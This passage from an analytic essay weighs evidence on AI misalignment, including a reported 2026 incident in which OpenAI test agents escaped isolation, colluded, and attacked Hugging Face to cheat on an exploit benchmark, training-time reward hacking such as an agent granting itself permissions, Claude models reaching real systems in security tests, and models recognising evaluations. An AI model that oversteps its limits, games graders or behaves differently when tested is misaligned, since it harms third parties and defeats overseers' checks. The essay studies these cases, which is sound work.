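None of these experiments involved a system beyond human ability. The CoinRun agent can only play CoinRun, and most of the models that Chen and colleagues corrected are much less capable than a leading chatbot. People could always see what had gone wrong, because they knew where the coin was and could recognize an answer in favour of slavery.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason to expect the results to get worse as AIs improve. Suppose a quirk in its training data makes an AI tend to guess that the answer to any logarithm problem starts with a 2. When it uses a wrong answer to design a bridge, the simulated bridge collapses, and a smart AI will track down the mistake. Now suppose another quirk has given it a slight wish to make people dependent on it. This wish causes no such failure, and if the AI notices it,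 the AI will judge it by the values it already has and may keep it.

Humans behave this way. A racing heart helps someone escape a tiger but not pass a mathematics exam, so people learn to calm themselves down. They could also notice that they enjoy sex for reasons that no longer have much to do with reproduction, but hardly anyone sees that as a fault to correct. This is the best use of the evolution analogy because it concerns what intelligent agents do with the goals they already have, so it doesn't depend on whether natural selection resembles gradient descent.

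The argument is weaker for an AI that wants, among other things, to have the goals its developers intended. Such an AI would treat the wish to make people dependent as a mistake and help remove it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts this but points out that someone must first give the AI the desire to have the intended goals, and make it strong enough to outweigh its other desires. Nobody has shown that current training does this, or that it can't.

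Human supervision will also become less useful as AIs do more of the research. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could go wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Some of the work has no clear test of success, so both people and AIs could overlook the same mistakes and conclude that the next system is safe when it isn't. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could measure, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

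They did try one case in which the student was more capable than the teacher. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a combined test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, and the test covered only the behaviours that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve.

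## Evidence from deployed systems and surveys of researchers

AI systems usually do roughly what people ask. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, and as far as anyone knows, hardly any of these led to anything worse than an unhelpful answer. But in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with their work. Both facts are evidence about premise 4, that the process that makes AIs doesn't reliably give them acceptable goals.

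The number of conversations people have had with deployed models is a poor guide to how often training produces an acceptable goal, because even a billion conversations with one model show only one result of training. Estimating how often this happens would require many separately trained models, and developers have made far fewer of those, mostly with similar methods and data. Ordinary requests also reveal little about a model's goals. A model that helps someone plan a meal might care about the person, about approval or about its score, and it would produce the same plan in each case.

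Routine use of chatbots still counts against the pessimistic view that training barely distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable goals. If that view were right, most models would have unacceptable goals and would help people only if they had worked out that helping served those goals. The chatbots of 2023 mostly did what users asked, and they were probably too weak to keep up such a pretence with millions of users.

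### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some of the usual safeguards and gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

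The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in if OpenAI let them work for longer.

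Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One decided to continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. These findings contradict early press coverage, which suggested that the agents had misunderstood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July, a month before the findings were published, that the agents might not have considered it cheating.

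A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this manipulative. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A handful considered alerting a human but none did, so the attack is hard to explain as a misread instruction.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they also wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader. If they had known this, they could have cheated immediately without attacking Hugging Face. The false belief therefore helps to explain why they attacked another company, but not why they wanted to cheat.

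Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Getting information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, the third row looks like instrumental convergence. Access to more computers was useful for many different tasks, so two thirds of the agents had it as a goal, although no human had asked them to get it.

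Self-preservation was less common than Bostrom's thesis might suggest. Some agents ran experiments that would help others to cheat, at the risk of crashing or failing their own tasks. Many of them thought they had already ruined their own chances and so had little to lose, but the experiments would still have done little for an agent that cared only about its own score.

The incident is probably best described as agents pursuing a proxy goal too far. OpenAI wanted a passing score to indicate skill, but the agents pursued the score in ways that made it useless as a measure of skill. It is less clear whether passing tests was a final goal that the agents would pursue everywhere. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

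A fixed final goal shouldn't disappear when someone changes the instructions. The result therefore fits Belrose and Pope's view that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger. It also fits an agent that badly wants to pass but obeys a clear rule to stay within bounds.

### How training contributed

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the training of the internal research model that had done most of the damage. It found that cheating and attempts to explore parts of the system that the task didn't involve had both become more common during training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the software offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra permissions, changed the time and received its reward. In another, it received a reward for copying a hidden program that OpenAI wanted it to recreate.

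In the CoinRun experiment the reward was correct, but here it was sometimes wrong, as in Anthropic's laboratory study of reward hacking. Developers can correct a faulty reward if they find it, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of those it has observed. But the company identified some of the cheating described here only after its agents had attacked another company.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether training reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the METR and Redwood investigation. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the records. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to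 notice if it had misled them.

### Claude and the simulation that was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

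If Claude believed those instructions, it thought it was attacking practice targets, as the testers wanted. Its mistake would then be factual, like that of the delivery drone with an error in its map, and the incidents would be weak evidence of a bad goal. But this applies only if the belief was reasonable. A model that saw clear signs that its target was a real company and continued anyway would be putting its task ahead of its limits, as the agents at OpenAI did.

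The rate of such cases depends on which transcripts we count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. Many of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

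Too little public information exists to classify another case, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This could result from a wrong goal, excessive persistence or a poor understanding of the scope.

### Developers' alignment assessments

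Companies also test for bad behaviour before they release a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best score so far on an automated audit that uses thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. The tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, so they should be better at detecting the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

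Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model gives more mixed results. The company tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. Refusing fewer malicious requests isn't necessarily a failure if "aligned" means obedient, but it clearly is if the model is supposed to share human values, or at least to leave people with outcomes they can tolerate.

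Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. In the system card for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed its increased uncertainty to the incidents in security tests. It makes sense to revise the rating after such evidence, but outsiders can't tell from either label what probability the company has in mind.

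Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes bad tendencies the company already knows about from unknown ones, which may appear only in certain contexts or affect everything a model does. The company thinks severe unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists several ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

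This weakness could make good test results almost worthless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden bad goal, and a model with good goals passes the tests 95% of the time. If a model with a bad goal would pass only 10% of the time, then a pass lowers the probability of a bad goal from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

If the model can recognize the tests and behaves well during them, it might pass 90% of the time even with a bad goal. A pass then lowers the probability that it has a bad goal only to about 19%.

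In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't say so (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). This doesn't show that the model behaved better because it noticed, but researchers can't rule that out just by reading what a model writes about its situation.

The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test and cheated anyway. They tried many times to mislead an automated grader they believed existed, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. This makes them poor examples of Carlsmith's schemers, who behave well in training so that they can gain power later. It also made their misconduct easier to find than a careful schemer's would have been.

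### Released models as a sample of possible AIs

Perfect knowledge of today's models would not settle how a superintelligence would behave. Almost all of today's leading models learned from vast amounts of human writing before developers trained them to be helpful. Their goals may therefore be much more human than those of a typical possible mind, so good behaviour by chatbots doesn't refute the claim that most possible minds would be bad for people. That behaviour is better evidence about what similar training would produce. But OpenAI's agents learned to cheat in a later stage of training, when they got rewards for completing tasks. If developers come to rely more on that stage, human writing may have less influence on the resulting models.

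The public also sees mainly the models that companies decide to release. Suppose a company trains 100 models, 40 of which have unacceptable goals. It tests them all, catches 36 of the 40 and releases the other 64. Only four of the released models, or about 6%, have unacceptable goals, so someone who studied only released models would greatly underestimate how often training produces such goals.

A bad model can do harm before its release. The research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and it caused the damage while OpenAI was testing it. A superintelligence might not have to wait for release either. This weakens the argument that the 6% is the relevant figure because testing is part of the process that makes AIs.

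Incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, but biased in the opposite direction. They are most likely to become public when something goes badly wrong, and the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in security tests of models that lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. It would therefore be misleading to estimate the average model's goals from the Hugging Face attack.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out on 13 July because they were not powerful enough to stop it. The same willingness to ignore limits could be disastrous in a system that nobody could lock out. A system with only a slight tendency to misbehave might not show it until it became that powerful. But a superintelligence would probably have known that OpenAI had no such grader and that Anthropic's "simulation" was real. Incidents that depend on such mistakes are therefore weaker evidence about a superintelligence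 than incidents in which an agent understands the situation and breaks the rules anyway.

### What AI researchers think of the argument

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Katja Grace, whose doubts about the case for catastrophe came up earlier, led the project. The survey asked respondents what they thought of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

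Russell argues that the danger comes from a machine's ability to make very good decisions, not from consciousness. The machine's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to specify, and a capable system will have instrumental reasons to survive and acquire resources. As with King Midas, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", because the machine may push something people care about to an extreme if the function leaves it out.

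The survey then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" 41% called it a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. In a 2016 version of the survey, 39% gave one of these two answers. In 2023, 36% said the problem was harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% said it was much harder. But respondents didn't generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

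These answers support the conclusion about superintelligence less than they might seem to. A respondent can think the problem is important and hard but still expect people to solve it. Russell's argument also isn't about the share of possible minds that would be friendly. It is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features, so a respondent could accept Russell's argument and reject every counting argument. The researchers gave these answers almost three years before the Hugging Face attack.

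Another question in the survey, closer to the conclusion, asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, which is alarming for a risk of this size but far from "probably". A different group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. That can't be less likely, because it includes the cases where people lose control, yet the median was only 5%. Differences like this suggest that many researchers don't have a firm estimate and that the wording of a question has a large effect on their answers.

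The survey shows that people in the field also take the alignment problem seriously. But its respondents are experts in building AI systems, and none of them has experience with a superintelligence. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody has had similar feedback about the goals of superintelligent machines, so a majority of researchers could easily be wrong in either direction.

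Many experts may also not know the arguments well. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control.

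The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who learn about them, in which case wider knowledge would increase concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the subject implausible may never read enough to learn its terms. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to explain the arguments and the main objections to a random half of a group of researchers, then compare their views with those of the other half.
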